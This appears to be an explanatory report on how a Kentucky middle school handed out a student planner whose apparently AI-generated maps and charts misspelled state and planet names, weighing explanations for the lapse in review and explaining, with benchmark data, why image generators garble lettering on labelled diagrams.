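# False facts in AI-generated school materials: the Kentucky student agenda of 2026 and the problem of publishing without review

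## What happened at Farnsley Middle School

Generative AI is software that produces new text or pictures from a written request, using patterns learned from large collections of examples. School staff can use it to draft lesson plans, worksheets, illustrations and letters to families, but its output sometimes contains errors. If a school uses the output without having a competent person check it first (unsupervised deployment), any errors reach students. In August 2026 Farnsley Middle School, a public school in Louisville, Kentucky, gave its students a printed planner with an apparently AI-generated map that labelled their state "Venecky". Within two weeks the story had spread from a local television station to news outlets across the United States and abroad.

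Two kinds of generative AI are relevant to the case. A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT use one to write their answers. An image generator makes pictures, including any lettering in them, from a written request. Many chatbots now offer both, so a school employee can ask the same chatbot for a paragraph about the moon and a labelled diagram of its phases.

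These tools also make different kinds of errors. A hallucination is a false or invented statement that an AI system presents as fact. In Charleston, students in a new school course on AI learn that a chatbot helping with a research paper may confidently present made-up studies (Fortune, 2026). Some researchers told Education Week (2024) that schools should say "mistake" rather than "hallucination", which they said makes light of mental health problems and may lead students to think of the software as humanlike. The word is still used, but it doesn't fit most of the errors in the Farnsley case. Those were garbled labels, which are misspelled, invented or unreadable lettering in AI-made pictures.

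### From the first day of school to the warning

Farnsley belongs to Jefferson County Public Schools (JCPS), the largest school district in Kentucky. Its school year began on Thursday, 6 August 2026, according to WDRB (2026), the Louisville television station that first reported the story. Farnsley students brought home a student agenda, a bound planner that schools issue, often with reference pages such as maps and tables. Families pay for the agenda through a yearly $10 instructional fee.

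On the drive home, one boy asked his mother, Stacey Morris, whether she knew that they lived in "Venecky". She told WDRB for its first report (2026) that she had no idea what he meant until she opened the agenda. She then found errors throughout the booklet. Morris emailed the principal that day and says she never received a response. Her account is the only public evidence on that point, though the district has not contradicted it.

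On Wednesday, 12 August, six days after school started, the district's executive officer of communications replied to an inquiry from WDRB about the agenda. The officer thanked the station for raising the matter and said that they had spoken with the school that day and that the school was communicating with parents. Farnsley administrators emailed teachers the same day to warn them of a "LOT of mistakes" on pages 19 through 36. Students had to tear out the whole section before any agenda went home, and teachers were to keep the loose sheets. The principal separately wrote to parents to notify them of "inaccurate information" in the agendas.

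That instruction came too late for at least one family, because Morris's son had taken his agenda home on the first day. It is unknown how many other students had already done the same.

Schanie's report, *'Venecky' instead of Kentucky* (2026), went online at 11 p.m. that Wednesday, so the school's warnings preceded it by hours at most. The reporter's questions, rather than Morris's email, may have prompted the warnings. The timing fits, and the communications officer's thanks suggest that the district office, at least, first heard of the problem from WDRB. But the school might already have been preparing its emails, and nobody has published anything that establishes the order of events within that day.

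WDRB also asked who had printed the agendas and whether other schools had received them. The article ends with "The district did respond before this was published", but "did" is probably a mistake for "did not", because the article contains no answer to either question. Morris wondered whether families at other schools had the same pages and had not noticed.

### What was wrong on the pages

The first report listed six mislabelled states and described the periodic table as distorted and the phases of the moon as unreadable. Later coverage added to the list. Vartabedian's (2026) *New York Post* story, *Students given AI slop with misspelled state names, faulty table of elements*, quoted three more state names from Morris. Burns's (2026) *Welcome to 'Mane'?*, in the *Bangor Daily News*, covered the error in Maine's name. Gizmodo's *Which AI Chatbot Did This School Use* (2026) covered errors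 about the planets. AInauten's *Kentucky Middle School Sends Students Home on First Day of Class* (2026) is a second-hand source for one more state, which appears in a headline it reproduced from the technology site Futurism.

| Correct name | Name in the agenda | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Venecky | WDRB |
| Louisiana | Lookoong | WDRB |
| Alabama | Alotome | WDRB |
| Illinois | Vitoiis | WDRB |
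| South Carolina | Sorth Cuanto | WDRB |
| Arizona | Arizone | WDRB |
| Texas | Taxas | Vartabedian |
| New Mexico | New Mizone | Vartabedian |
| Oklahoma | Olkchoma | Vartabedian |
| Maine | Mane | Burns |
| North Dakota | North Dahota | AInauten |
| Saturn | Sature | Gizmodo |
| (no such planet) | Marc | Gizmodo |

Nearly everything in the table is a garbled label. Some are one letter away from the right name, such as "Taxas", "Mane" and "Sature". Others barely resemble it, and few people would connect "Lookoong" with Louisiana without the map. "New Mizone" looks like a mix of New Mexico and neighbouring Arizona. The moon phases also count as garbled labels, because their lettering is illegible and so makes no claim, true or false.

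The extra planet is harder to classify. "Marc" may be Mars, misspelled and drawn a second time. But even with the spelling corrected, the diagram would show one planet too many, so the extra planet is a false statement in picture form, whatever produced it. Salon's *Welcome to Venecky?* also mentioned misidentified planets, without saying which ones. If the page had a correctly spelled name beside the wrong planet, that would be a false statement too.

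The periodic table could contain errors of both kinds. An element's position in the table gives the number of protons in its atoms and groups it with elements that behave similarly, so a real chemical symbol in the wrong box is a factual error even if nothing is misspelled. Gizmodo called the table nonsense, but none of these outlets checked it box by box, so the number of such errors is unknown.

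The two kinds of error call for different checks. Proofreading means reading a document for visible mistakes, without comparing its claims with a source. It is enough to catch "Vitoiis", since any adult who reads the word on a map of the United States will know it is wrong. But suppose the agenda had said "Kentucky became a state in 1796." A proofreader could reasonably approve that sentence, because it is grammatical, correctly spelled and plausible. Kentucky actually joined the Union in 1792, and Tennessee joined in 1796. Finding that error takes fact-checking, which means comparing each factual claim in a document with a reliable source.

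None of the coverage reported a fluent false sentence of this kind in the Farnsley agenda. AInauten's summary mentions accompanying text that turned into nonsense phrases, but that is also garbling. The Futurism headline called the errors "hallucinations", which is accurate for the extra planet and perhaps for parts of the periodic table. It is misleading for the rest, because most of the errors at Farnsley were garbled lettering inside pictures.

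Reporters and parents picked out the most absurd examples, and nobody has published a complete list of the mistakes on those 18 pages. If the pages also contained subtler factual errors, people would probably have missed them.

### A planner, not a lesson packet

As the story spread, news outlets described the agenda as other kinds of school material. The Nashville rock station 102.9 The Buzz reported in *A.I. Butchers Middle School Workbook* (2026) that the school had handed out error-filled workbooks. The *Bangor Daily News* called the agenda a packet. Vartabedian described "instructional packets teachers assigned" and wrote that Morris was appalled by "the lesson". Rosen's (2026) headline on the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat, *הפדיחה שנכנסה לספרי הלימוד*, went furthest, translating roughly as "the blunder that got into the textbooks".

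The pages were reference material at the back or middle of a planner, not a lesson packet or a textbook, and there is no report of any teacher assigning them. The difference affects what one thinks failed. A lesson packet implies that a teacher chose the material for a class and taught from it. A textbook usually has a publisher and often needs official approval before schools can buy it. A planner that a school makes for itself may not have been through a teacher's selection, a publisher or an approval process, and people may not think of it as teaching material.

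The errors could still mislead students. Schools put maps and periodic tables in planners so that students can look things up, and students have no particular reason to doubt what is printed there. But given the correction, the case is evidence about how one school produced a supplementary document, and much weaker evidence about how the district chooses what to teach.

### What the records showed

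On 21 August, nine days after its first report, WDRB published a second, based on records it had obtained. According to those records, Farnsley designed the agenda and JCPS printed it, at a cost of more than $3,000. Only two other schools in the district, Shelby Academy and Schaffner Traditional Elementary, produced their own agendas. The rest used an outside vendor.

The records rule out the possibility that Farnsley's agenda was a faulty planner that a company had sold to many schools, which was roughly what Morris had feared. They do not show whether the agendas at Shelby and Schaffner were accurate, although WDRB reported no errors in either. The sums were small. At $10 a copy, the fees of about 300 families would cover a $3,000 bill, but the coverage gives neither the exact cost nor the number of copies.

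The district's spokesperson, Barnard Baker, gave its fullest response in a statement to WDRB for the same report. Baker acknowledged "inaccurate content that appeared in supplemental pages" and said that it did not meet the district's standards for accuracy. According to Baker, school leaders promptly notified staff and families once they identified the errors, removed the pages from use, and began reviewing how the content got into the publication. Baker called the matter an isolated incident at one school that did not involve a districtwide publication, a curriculum resource or the process for instructional materials, and said the district would use it to reinforce its existing expectations for reviewing materials.

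The claim that the agenda was not a districtwide publication agrees with the records. The word "promptly" is more doubtful. It is defensible if measured from when school leaders read the pages themselves, but by Morris's account the principal had an email about the errors six days before the warning went out. The school designed the agenda but the district printed it, so describing the problem as a school-level issue leaves out the district's part.

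Baker also mentioned existing expectations for review, but did not say what they were or whether anyone at Farnsley had followed them. Baker emphasized "professional judgment and careful proofreading". Careful proofreading would have caught the errors that reporters described.

WDRB put several questions to the district that it did not answer:

- why only a few schools designed their own agendas;
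- which staff member or members designed this one;
- whether anyone faces disciplinary action;
- whether parents will get their $10 back.

WDRB's report of 21 August appears to be the latest substantial news of the case. As of early December 2026, no findings from the school's review and no announcements about refunds or discipline have surfaced.

### What is established and what is inferred

The agenda clearly contained errors. The district has admitted to inaccurate content, the administrators' email lists the page numbers, and the map has circulated widely. WDRB's records show which institutions designed and printed the agenda, but the person who made the pages is still unknown.

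The claim that an AI system produced the pages is an inference. Salon noted on 15 August that JCPS had not confirmed it, and Baker's statement did not confirm it either. Baker mentioned AI tools only in a general list of possible sources of information, alongside online resources and published materials. WDRB wrote of "seemingly AI-generated errors".

The inference is still strong, mainly because other explanations fit the errors poorly. A person typing state names might produce "Taxas" or "Arizone", but it is hard to see how they would arrive at "Lookoong" and "Vitoiis". Morris told WDRB that the errors were not a misprint, and she was surely right in the ordinary sense of the word, because a faulty press can smear or drop letters but does not produce new names. Gizmodo tried several chatbots on 18 August and got a similarly garbled map from one of them.

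Gizmodo also found what it took to be AI-made pictures on the district's website, including children with too many fingers and a tablet hovering in the air. This circumstantial evidence suggests that someone working for JCPS had published AI images with obvious faults before, which makes a similar lapse at Farnsley easier to believe, but it does not show who made the agenda or how. The district had been open about its interest in AI. It told WDRB for *JCPS teachers using AI to build lesson plans* that the technology would support teachers and not replace them.

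The tool that produced the pages is unknown. Gizmodo suggested Google's image generator, or another major generator from about a year earlier, when such mistakes were more common. In that case, the pictures would have sat unused until someone needed them. It also suggested an obscure product sold specifically to schools. No public evidence favours one of these over the others, and the district did not answer Gizmodo's questions.

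As context, Salon cited a special examination of JCPS that the state auditor, Allison Ball, had released in June. The nearly 500-page document criticises the district for overspending, for lacking a cohesive strategic plan and for a workplace culture in which employees reported fear of retaliation. There is no evidence that these problems contributed to the errors in the agenda, though it is possible, for instance, that a staff member saw the map and preferred not to raise it. The examination came out before the school year in which the agenda appeared.

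It is also an inference that nobody checked the pages. Morris said, "Someone did not look at what they were handing out to the ..." The errors are so large that this is probably right, and Baker nearly conceded it in remarks about reviewing materials before distribution. Still, several people had a chance to see the pages before any student did: whoever designed the agenda, the district's printing staff, and the staff who gave it out. JCPS has not said whether the school had made anyone responsible for reading the agenda, whether that person skimmed or skipped the pages, or whether the district expects its printers to check the content of what they print.

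## Four explanations of the failure

Without the findings of the school's review, any account of why the agenda reached students is partly guesswork. There are four plausible explanations: the school failed to check its work, AI tools are too unreliable for this kind of job, the district's management made such a mistake likely, or the school used an outdated tool. Few people have argued for any of these about Farnsley specifically. Many of the arguments are about AI in schools generally, so applying them to the agenda is an inference.

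### The school did not check its work

The district gave the simplest explanation. In a statement for WDRB's *New records show Farnsley Middle School designed seemingly AI-generated agenda*, district spokesperson Barnard Baker described the errors as an isolated lapse and said that staff should verify information from any source before sharing it with students. On this view, AI is one source among many and needs no special rule.

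Gizmodo made a fuller argument for the same conclusion. If someone found something on a sketchy website through Google and gave it to students without fact-checking it, blaming Google would make little sense. Likewise, whoever looked at the map needed to recognise that it was wrong. Stacey Morris, the parent who reported the errors, took the same view. The argument is especially strong here because the errors were obvious enough for a student to spot.

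Gizmodo did not accept that the lapse was isolated, though. It pointed to faulty AI images on the district's website and suggested that the problem might extend beyond the person who made the agenda.

The comparison with a search engine is more useful for assigning blame than for preventing errors, because how carefully someone needs to read a page depends on where it came from. A person who copies a map from a published atlas can reasonably check only that it printed properly, because an editor has already checked the names. Nobody has checked the names on a map from an image generator, so someone has to read every label. A staff member who doesn't know this may give both maps the same quick look.

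The remedy is for someone to read the material before the school hands it out. Reading this agenda's 18 pages of maps and charts might have taken an hour, and would almost certainly have stopped the school from distributing it. A review would catch fewer of the subtler errors, because a misplaced chemical symbol is much easier to miss than an obvious mistake like "Vitoiis". Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families and schools, told Education Week (2025) that novice teachers may lack the experience to detect problems in the output of AI teaching tools.

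This explanation would look much weaker if the school's review found that somebody had read the pages and approved them. It would also look weaker if many other schools had made the same mistake, since the district attributes the failure to a lapse at one school.

### AI tools are too unreliable for reference material

Before the 2026 school year, teachers and principals in Charleston, South Carolina, watched instructor Amanda Bickerstaff ask an AI tool for a map of the world. *The trick to getting kids to stop trusting AI* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026) reports that the tool spelled Mali "Mail", labelled Egypt "Sopth", put "Africa" where Libya should be and got dozens of other names wrong. Bickerstaff is the founder of AI for Education, which trains teachers and helps schools draft AI policies. She recommends the demonstration to anyone who wants to keep children from trusting these tools too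 much.

LEARN Quebec's *Why AI Literacy Can't Be Left to Chance* (2026) argued that generative AI tools predict rather than think, that they hallucinate confidently, and that their makers design them to please users rather than to be accurate. If that is right, users can't judge a page's accuracy by its polish or tell from the output alone which facts to doubt. In *Education Hazards of Generative AI*, Benjamin Riley of Cognitive Resonance and Paul Bruno of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign warned that misconceptions about how language models work may lead to ineffective or even harmful teaching practices.

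The remedy is to avoid using the tools for some tasks. Rebecca Winthrop, who directs the Center for Universal Education at the Brookings Institution, told Gecker and Bynum that good AI literacy "includes knowing when not to use it". Education Week (2025) noted in an introduction to an interview about AI in teaching that many teachers remained doubtful about using AI for anything beyond emails to parents or grading guidelines.

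None of these people was discussing Farnsley, and Bickerstaff and Winthrop both want schools to teach careful use. The claim that AI tools should not supply facts to schools without tight limits goes further than either of them did, but it suits this case well. Accurate maps of the United States and accurate periodic tables are free online, so a rule against generating them would not have burdened the school. Such a rule would be harder to apply to an explanation of the moon's phases for 11-year-olds, because a ready-made text may not fit the class.

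The Charleston map shows that a tool in use in 2026 could fail as badly as whatever produced the agenda. It does not show how often that happens, because Bickerstaff presumably chose a request she expected to go wrong. If current tools nearly always got such maps right, the case for tight limits would be much weaker. That case would also not apply to Farnsley if the pages turned out not to be AI-made, though the school would still have failed to check them.

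### The district's management made the mistake likely

On this account, AI tools let one employee produce pages of reference material in minutes, staff were short of time, and nobody was assigned to check the result. A bad publication was therefore bound to happen eventually, and disciplining the person who made it would not prevent another.

Salon came closest to arguing this about Farnsley. It described the agenda alongside state auditor Allison Ball's examination of the district and called it a "highly visible example of failed oversight". But it did not claim that staff lacked time or that nobody had the job of checking. Those premises are inferences that the coverage of the case does not attribute to anyone by name.

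There is good evidence that the tools are popular and that schools have adopted them with little preparation. Trust and Maloy, in *AI-generated lesson plans fall short on inspiring students and promoting critical thinking*, cite a September 2025 Gallup survey which found that 60% of American schoolteachers were using AI in their work, most commonly to prepare and plan lessons. PBS's *Education Matters* gave a figure of 70% for planning, making content and saving time. Gaines (2026), in *Schools are experimenting with AI with little evidence or policy*, called research on how AI can help students extremely limited. Ofgang (2026), in *Everyone Hates AI. Where Did Schools Go Wrong?*, blamed the loss of much of the goodwill towards AI on mistakes in how schools embraced it.

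The audit gives some idea of working conditions in the district. Kentucky's Republican-controlled legislature ordered it in 2024, News From The States reported, and the office of Ball, a Republican, carried it out with outside education consultants. According to the Kentucky Auditor's *Auditor Ball Releases JCPS Special Examination Outlining a Roadmap for the Future* (2026), the district had about 222 vacant teaching positions in 2025. Nearly half of the school-based staff who answered a survey agreed that vacancies at their school made their jobs harder. Ball also said that some employees would not report even illegal conduct for fear of losing their jobs.

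The district was also short of money. WDRB reported that earlier in 2026 the district approved a reorganisation that eliminated or restructured hundreds of central office roles as it tried to close a $188 million budget gap. It also cut nearly $25 million from the flexible funds it gives schools. A school in that position has a reason to save effort and may find fewer people at the central office to ask for help.

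Other details in the audit point the opposite way. The district has one school administrator for every 137.5 students, while comparable districts have one for every 180 to 200, so it is not clear that Farnsley lacked someone senior to read 18 pages. Much of the reported fear of retaliation dates from the tenure of the previous superintendent, Marty Pollio. His successor, Brian Yearwood, acknowledged that he noticed it when he arrived but did not think it unusual for a district of that size. The audit covered July 2022 to June 2025, a period that ended more than a year before the agenda came out, and Ball's summary of the findings does not mention AI or printed materials.

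How the school and district produced the agenda is better evidence than the audit. Nearly every other school in the district bought its planners from a vendor, which presumably employs proofreaders. A school that designs its own planner becomes responsible for proofreading it, but may not realise this. Farnsley also sent the file to the district for printing, so the school and the district could each have assumed that the other had checked the pages.

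The remedy is to make one person responsible for approving printed material and to give that person time to do it. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises schools to work with teachers on a process for reviewing AI-generated materials before classroom use, to train staff, and to supervise novice teachers more closely when they use AI. Common Sense Media (2025) assessed four products offered to teachers and rated the category a moderate risk if schools adopted them without training and oversight. But this advice concerns teaching, so a school could follow it and still fail to review a planner.

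Review also takes staff time. In testimony submitted to the US Senate committee responsible for education, Mote warned that state requirements without dedicated funding leave schools "vulnerable and under-supported".

This explanation would be much weaker if someone at Farnsley had both the duty and the time to check the agenda but didn't. Shelby Academy and Schaffner Traditional Elementary, the two other schools that made their own planners, offer another test because they worked under the same district management. If their planners were also made with AI but were accurate, something particular to Farnsley probably mattered more, although three schools are too few to settle it.

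### The school used an outdated or weak tool

One explanation is that the agenda's errors belong to a passing stage of the technology. Nobody has made this argument in full about Farnsley, but Gizmodo suggested that the pictures might have come from an older generator or an obscure product, and some educators think newer tools have largely solved the problem. One of them, the special educator Lisa Berghoff, wrote in *AI Images Gone Bananas* (2025) that AI tools had been terrible at producing reliable images and infographics "Until now", meaning the release of Google's Nano Banana Pro image generator. If this is right, schools should get better tools and discard old AI-made pictures rather than write elaborate rules for a problem that is disappearing.

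Gizmodo's test gives this view some support. On 18 August 2026, ChatGPT, Grok and Claude all drew accurate maps of the United States, though Claude abbreviated the state names. Their periodic tables also looked accurate. Google's Gemini produced a gibberish map that gave Montana a neighbour called "Nontana". The test was informal, and Gizmodo did not report how many times it tried each chatbot.

The one failure counts against Berghoff's optimism, because it came from Google's own chatbot eight months after her post. Google has released more than one version of Nano Banana, and Gizmodo did not specify which one Gemini used, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But a busy school employee may not know which version they are using either. And if someone at Farnsley had saved the pictures a year earlier, as Gizmodo suggested, a better generator would not have corrected them,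 and someone would still have had to check the old files.

Better spelling might also leave other errors in place. *The Nano Banana Image* (2025), a post on the blog of the education researcher Stephen Downes, compares a manuscript about ethics with an infographic that Nano Banana made from it. The infographic presented the topic as balancing the use of analytics against responsibility and a duty of care, although the manuscript argues against treating ethics as a balance. A reader who did not know the manuscript could not have spotted this error by proofreading. As image generators improve, schools might therefore see fewer errors like "Venecky" and more errors that only fact-checking can catch.

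This explanation would not hold for Farnsley if the district revealed that the pages came from a current, widely used generator. The broader optimism would be unwarranted if newer tools still often garbled labels, or if they spelled everything correctly but got facts wrong just as often.

### Which explanations are compatible

All four explanations could be partly true. An old generator might have produced the map, an employee who did not know its weaknesses might have pasted it into the agenda, and the school might have had nobody to read the file before it went to the printer. Some writers combine the explanations. Riley and Bruno, for example, warned about the hazards of language models but also wrote that educators "bear the ultimate responsibility" for instruction.

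The explanations conflict on only three points. The district called this an isolated incident, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that its management made such incidents likely. If the source of an error hardly matters, schools need more careful readers rather than special limits on AI or a better image generator. People who want lasting limits expect the tools to remain unreliable, while optimists like Berghoff expect new versions to fix the problem.

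### The questions that divide them

The choice between limiting AI tools and upgrading them depends mostly on how often current tools make errors. Even a low error rate per label can be too high for a school. If a generator spelled each state's name correctly 98% of the time, a map of all 50 states would still contain one misspelled name on average. False statements should be counted separately from spelling errors, because a tool that spells better may still get as many facts wrong.

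The district's remedy depends on whether people who check AI output notice its errors. NEPC's *An Illustrated Guide to Resisting “AI Is Inevitable” in Education*, which came from Riley's organisation, quotes research on "cognitive surrender", in which users stop evaluating an AI system's answer and adopt its judgment as their own. The researchers distinguish this from using a calculator for a single task. If cognitive surrender is common among school staff, telling them to proofread will achieve less than the district hopes, particularly when the text reads well.

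Whether the case was isolated depends on materials from other Louisville schools and from outside the city. Baker's statement did not mention any check of the planners from Shelby and Schaffner. Similar errors in other districts, or in documents from education departments, would suggest causes beyond Farnsley's staff.

It also matters whether any existing rule covers a student planner. Baker said the incident did not involve the district's process for instructional materials. The Kentucky Department of Education's *AI in Kentucky K-12, November 2026* (2026) leaves each district to decide how much AI its schools use, based on its comfort with the technology, so a binding rule might have to come from the district. If the district already required someone to verify documents like the planner, Farnsley broke a rule. If its rules cover only the curriculum, any of its schools could print a newsletter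 or handbook with similar errors without breaking one.

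## Why image generators misspell maps and charts

Image generators garble labels because of how they turn a request into a picture. The best generators of late 2026 spell far better than those of 2025, but a map with 50 labels is an unusually hard test.

### From a request to a picture

Suppose someone asks an image generator of the kind that was standard until about 2025 for a map of the United States with every state labelled. The software first splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and replaces each token with its number on that list. A common word usually has its own number. "Kentucky" might become 9,417, and nothing about that number indicates that the word has eight letters or starts with a K.

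A neural network called a text encoder then converts the tokens into longer lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the request. These numbers are good enough for deciding what to draw but much less useful for spelling, because the encoder never receives the letters and can only learn about them indirectly from its training text.

A second network makes the picture, usually by a process called diffusion. It starts with random noise and removes some of it at each of several dozen steps, guided by the encoder's output, until a picture is left. To save computing time, most generators do this on a compressed version of the image and expand it to full size at the end. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, compressed each block of 8 by 8 pixels into four numbers. A letter in a small state's name may be only about one block wide, which leaves very little information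 to distinguish an "h" from a "k".

The network has learned from millions of captioned pictures what lettering on a map looks like, including its size, its spacing and the mix of tall and short letters. It can reproduce all of this and still misspell the words. Small errors do no harm in most parts of a picture, since a coastline can be slightly off and still look like a coastline. But *UltraText Bench* (2026), a test of how well generators reproduce long texts, points out that one wrong character can invalidate a word, a price or a phone number.

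*TextCanvasBench* (Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave nine image generators the same 1,600 requests for text-heavy pictures. It gave each picture two scores from 0 to 100, one for whether the letters were well formed and one for whether the text was correct and complete. With English instructions, the open generator FLUX.1 scored 71 for its letters and 13 for its text. Most of its letters were real letters, but they rarely spelled what the user had asked for.

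### What better spelling information fixed

*Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (Liu, Garrette and colleagues at Google, 2022) tested how much of the problem came from the tokens, starting with how well text encoders alone could spell words letter by letter. The largest version of T5, the encoder in Google's Imagen generator, spelled only 66% of the most common English words correctly. It did no better on common words than on rare ones, because 87% of the common words were single tokens, so its input did not include their letters. ByT5, a similar encoder that reads text one byte at a time, scored 98%.

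The researchers then trained image generators with each kind of encoder and asked for signs with a single word, making four pictures for each of 500 words. They checked the spelling with text-recognition software. With encoders that process individual letters, the best spelling accuracy rose from 75% to 94% on common words and from 47% to 83% on rare ones.

The types of error also changed. Generators with the older encoder turned "Toronto" into "Torondo" and "fought" into "fighted", which suggests that they based spelling on sound and grammar. Those errors disappeared when the encoder received the individual letters, but the generators still dropped, repeated, merged and misshaped letters. Liu and colleagues attributed these remaining errors to the network that draws the picture. Some of the Farnsley labels, such as "Mane", which is missing a letter, look like this second type, though it's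 impossible to tell from a finished label which part of the software failed.

Compression can't be the whole explanation either. The generators in this experiment drew small pictures directly in pixels, without compressing them, and still made mistakes.

### How newer generators differ

*UltraText Bench* surveys several ways developers have since tried to fix the problem. Some systems give the drawing network an outline of each word to follow. Others use a language model to plan where each piece of text will go before drawing starts, or use text-recognition software during training to reward correct spelling. Still others combine language and image generation in a single network.

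Less is public about the commercial products that a school is likely to use. Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025) reported that image generators had struggled for years to produce clean text, until Google released Nano Banana Pro on 20 November 2025. Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026), a blog post, attributed the improvement in OpenAI's GPT Image 2 to its "Thinking Mode", in which a language model plans the layout and works out the text before the drawing begins. That is plausible, because large language models spell well even though they also use tokens. Liu and colleagues found in 2022 that a sufficiently large one could spell over 99% of English words. But OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to confirm how much each part of the design contributes.

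Combining the generator with other software also helps. In *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026), a generator working with language-model agents scored 97.0 out of 100 on a test of long English texts, and 98.0 when the agents used the more capable GPT-6. Another generator, SenseNova-U1.5, scored 98.8 on the same test without agents.

### Error rates on school diagrams

In *CAGE*, the most relevant study for schools, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (April 2026) wrote 400 requests for diagrams on standard school topics: 110 in biology, 100 in mathematics and 95 each in chemistry and physics. Each request listed the required labels. One was for a diagram of the human digestive system with nine labels, from the mouth to the rectum.

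The researchers ran text-recognition software on every picture and calculated the label exact-match rate, the share of requested labels that appear correctly spelled. Missing labels count as errors. Six people with experience in educational publishing or instructional design also rated the visual appeal of a sample of 200 diagrams from 1 to 5.

| Method | System | Label exact-match rate | Visual appeal |
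|---|---|---|---|
| Open image generator | Stable Diffusion XL | 11.3% | 3.8 |
| Open image generator | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 14.9% | 3.9 |
| Open image generator | Flux.1-dev | 18.7% | 4.1 |
| Commercial image generator | Gemini | 59.1% | 3.8 |
| Commercial image generator | DALL·E 3 | 64.3% | 4.0 |
| Commercial image generator | GPT-4o | 73.8% | 4.2 |
| Language model writing drawing code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.6% | 2.0 |
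| Language model writing drawing code | GPT-4o | 97.2% | 2.1 |
| Drawing code, then an image generator | CAGE | 92.4% | 3.9 |

GPT-4o appears twice because it can either generate a picture directly or write a program that draws one. It got about a quarter of the labels wrong when it generated pictures directly and about 3% wrong when it wrote programs. People liked the accurate diagrams least, so a teacher choosing by appearance would tend to pick the pictures with the most errors.

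The researchers designed their own method, CAGE, to achieve both. A language model writes code that draws a plain diagram, and an image generator then restyles it while keeping to the outlines. The software covers the labels during restyling and reprints them afterwards in an ordinary font. The researchers say this keeps the labels perfect, but CAGE's rate of 92.4% is lower than the rate for code alone. Either some labels were lost, or the text-recognition software had more trouble reading them against a busier background.

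The systems in this study date from before 2026, and some are much older, such as DALL·E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023. The figures are a reasonable guide to what a school might have got from an image generator in 2025 or earlier, but they are little help in judging the best tools available when Farnsley gave out its agenda.

### The chance of a perfect map

A rate of 73.8% is a bigger problem for a map of the United States, which needs 50 labels, than for a diagram with only a handful. If each label is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that the whole map is right is *p*⁵⁰.

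| Chance that each label is right | Average number of wrong labels | Chance of a perfect map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.738 | 13 | about 1 in 4 million |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 95% |

A generator that gets 99% of labels right would still get at least one label wrong on about two maps in five. A periodic table is harder because it has 118 symbols. At 99% accuracy per symbol, the chance of a perfect table is only 31%.

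Real errors are not independent, though, and the departures from independence push in different directions.

Errors may cluster, leaving some pictures clean and others badly garbled, which raises the chance of a perfect map. In the extreme case, a generator could get every label right on 73.8% of its maps and every label wrong on the rest. Its label exact-match rate would match the first row of the table, but its chance of a perfect map would be 73.8% instead of almost nothing. Kukreja and colleagues seem to assume something closer to this extreme when they estimate that about 30% of commercial images would need to be remade. If errors were independent, a nine-label diagram would be entirely right only about 6% of the time at the GPT-4o rate, and a teacher would need around 15 attempts to get a clean one.

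Some words are also harder for generators to spell than others, which lowers the chance of a perfect map. Liu and colleagues found that generators with the older encoder misspelled at least 10% of common words every time, in all four pictures. If a generator always misspells "Massachusetts", it will never produce a perfect map, even if it spells the other 49 states correctly.

The share of labels spelled correctly may fall as labels are added. The generator in *LLaDA-Image* (2026) got 89.2% of words right in pictures with two pieces of text and 85.7% in pictures with five. Most school diagrams have far fewer labels than a map of the states, so a rate measured on them probably overstates how accurately the generator would label the map. But the rate could also be too low, because state names are more familiar than many of the biology and chemistry terms in the CAGE study, and text-recognition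 software sometimes marks a correct label as wrong. When Liu and colleagues checked a sample by hand, 34% of the apparent errors from one of their better generators were correct.

So the calculation is mainly useful for showing how accurate each label has to be before a school can expect a map without errors. The 1 in 4 million figure is not a realistic estimate for any particular tool.

### Tests of the leading generators of late 2026

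The leading generators have come much closer to that level. *UltraText Bench* covers 24 generators or versions of generators, with 432 requests in English and Chinese at three levels of difficulty. The hardest English requests average about 2,400 characters. At this level of difficulty, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 scored 38 out of 100, GPT Image 1.5 scored 77 and GPT Image 2 scored 99. Google's Nano Banana 2 scored 97. GPT Image 1 is the developers' version of the GPT-4o image generator in the CAGE study, so the best commercial system in that study was two generations old when GPT Image 2 came out in April 2026.

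Most of this progress would not show up on easier tests. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports that GPT Image 1 scored 0.956 and GPT Image 2 scored 0.960 in English on LongText-Bench, but warns that the test mostly uses texts of under 100 characters. The names of the 50 states total more than 400 letters. Someone who tried an older generator on a poster with a short title could easily have concluded that it was ready to label a map.

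An AI system assigned the *UltraText Bench* scores by looking at the pictures, so a score of 99 does not mean that 99% of the characters were right. The system gave full marks to at least one picture in which some small characters were degraded. *SciDiagBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for caution about AI judges. The language model GPT-5.4 failed to identify severe defects, such as missing characters and overlapping text, in 52 of the 98 scientific diagrams that had them.

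Zhaoqianqian and colleagues tested whether image generators kept 192 specified facts in pictures with varying amounts of other text. GPT Image 2 kept 189 of them and Nano Banana Pro kept 191. These facts were not map labels, so any comparison is rough. But if the same rates applied to the names of the 50 states, and errors were independent, GPT Image 2 would label every state correctly on a little under half of its maps, and Nano Banana Pro on about three quarters.

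A map of the states falls into the hardest category in that study, pictures with more than 30 separate pieces of text. Two of the weaker generators did noticeably worse in that category, while GPT Image 2's lettering stayed comparatively good. GPT Image 2 scored 71 for correct and complete text across the whole test, the highest of the nine generators. That score suggests the problem isn't solved, but it doesn't mean that 29% of the words were misspelled, because it also drops for missing and extra text, and many of the pictures had far more text than a map.

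These tests are also usually easier than real requests, because each prompt contains the exact text that should appear. Someone who asks for a map of the United States is unlikely to type out all 50 state names, so the system has to supply the names as well as draw them. Systems that first plan the text with a language model probably have an advantage here.

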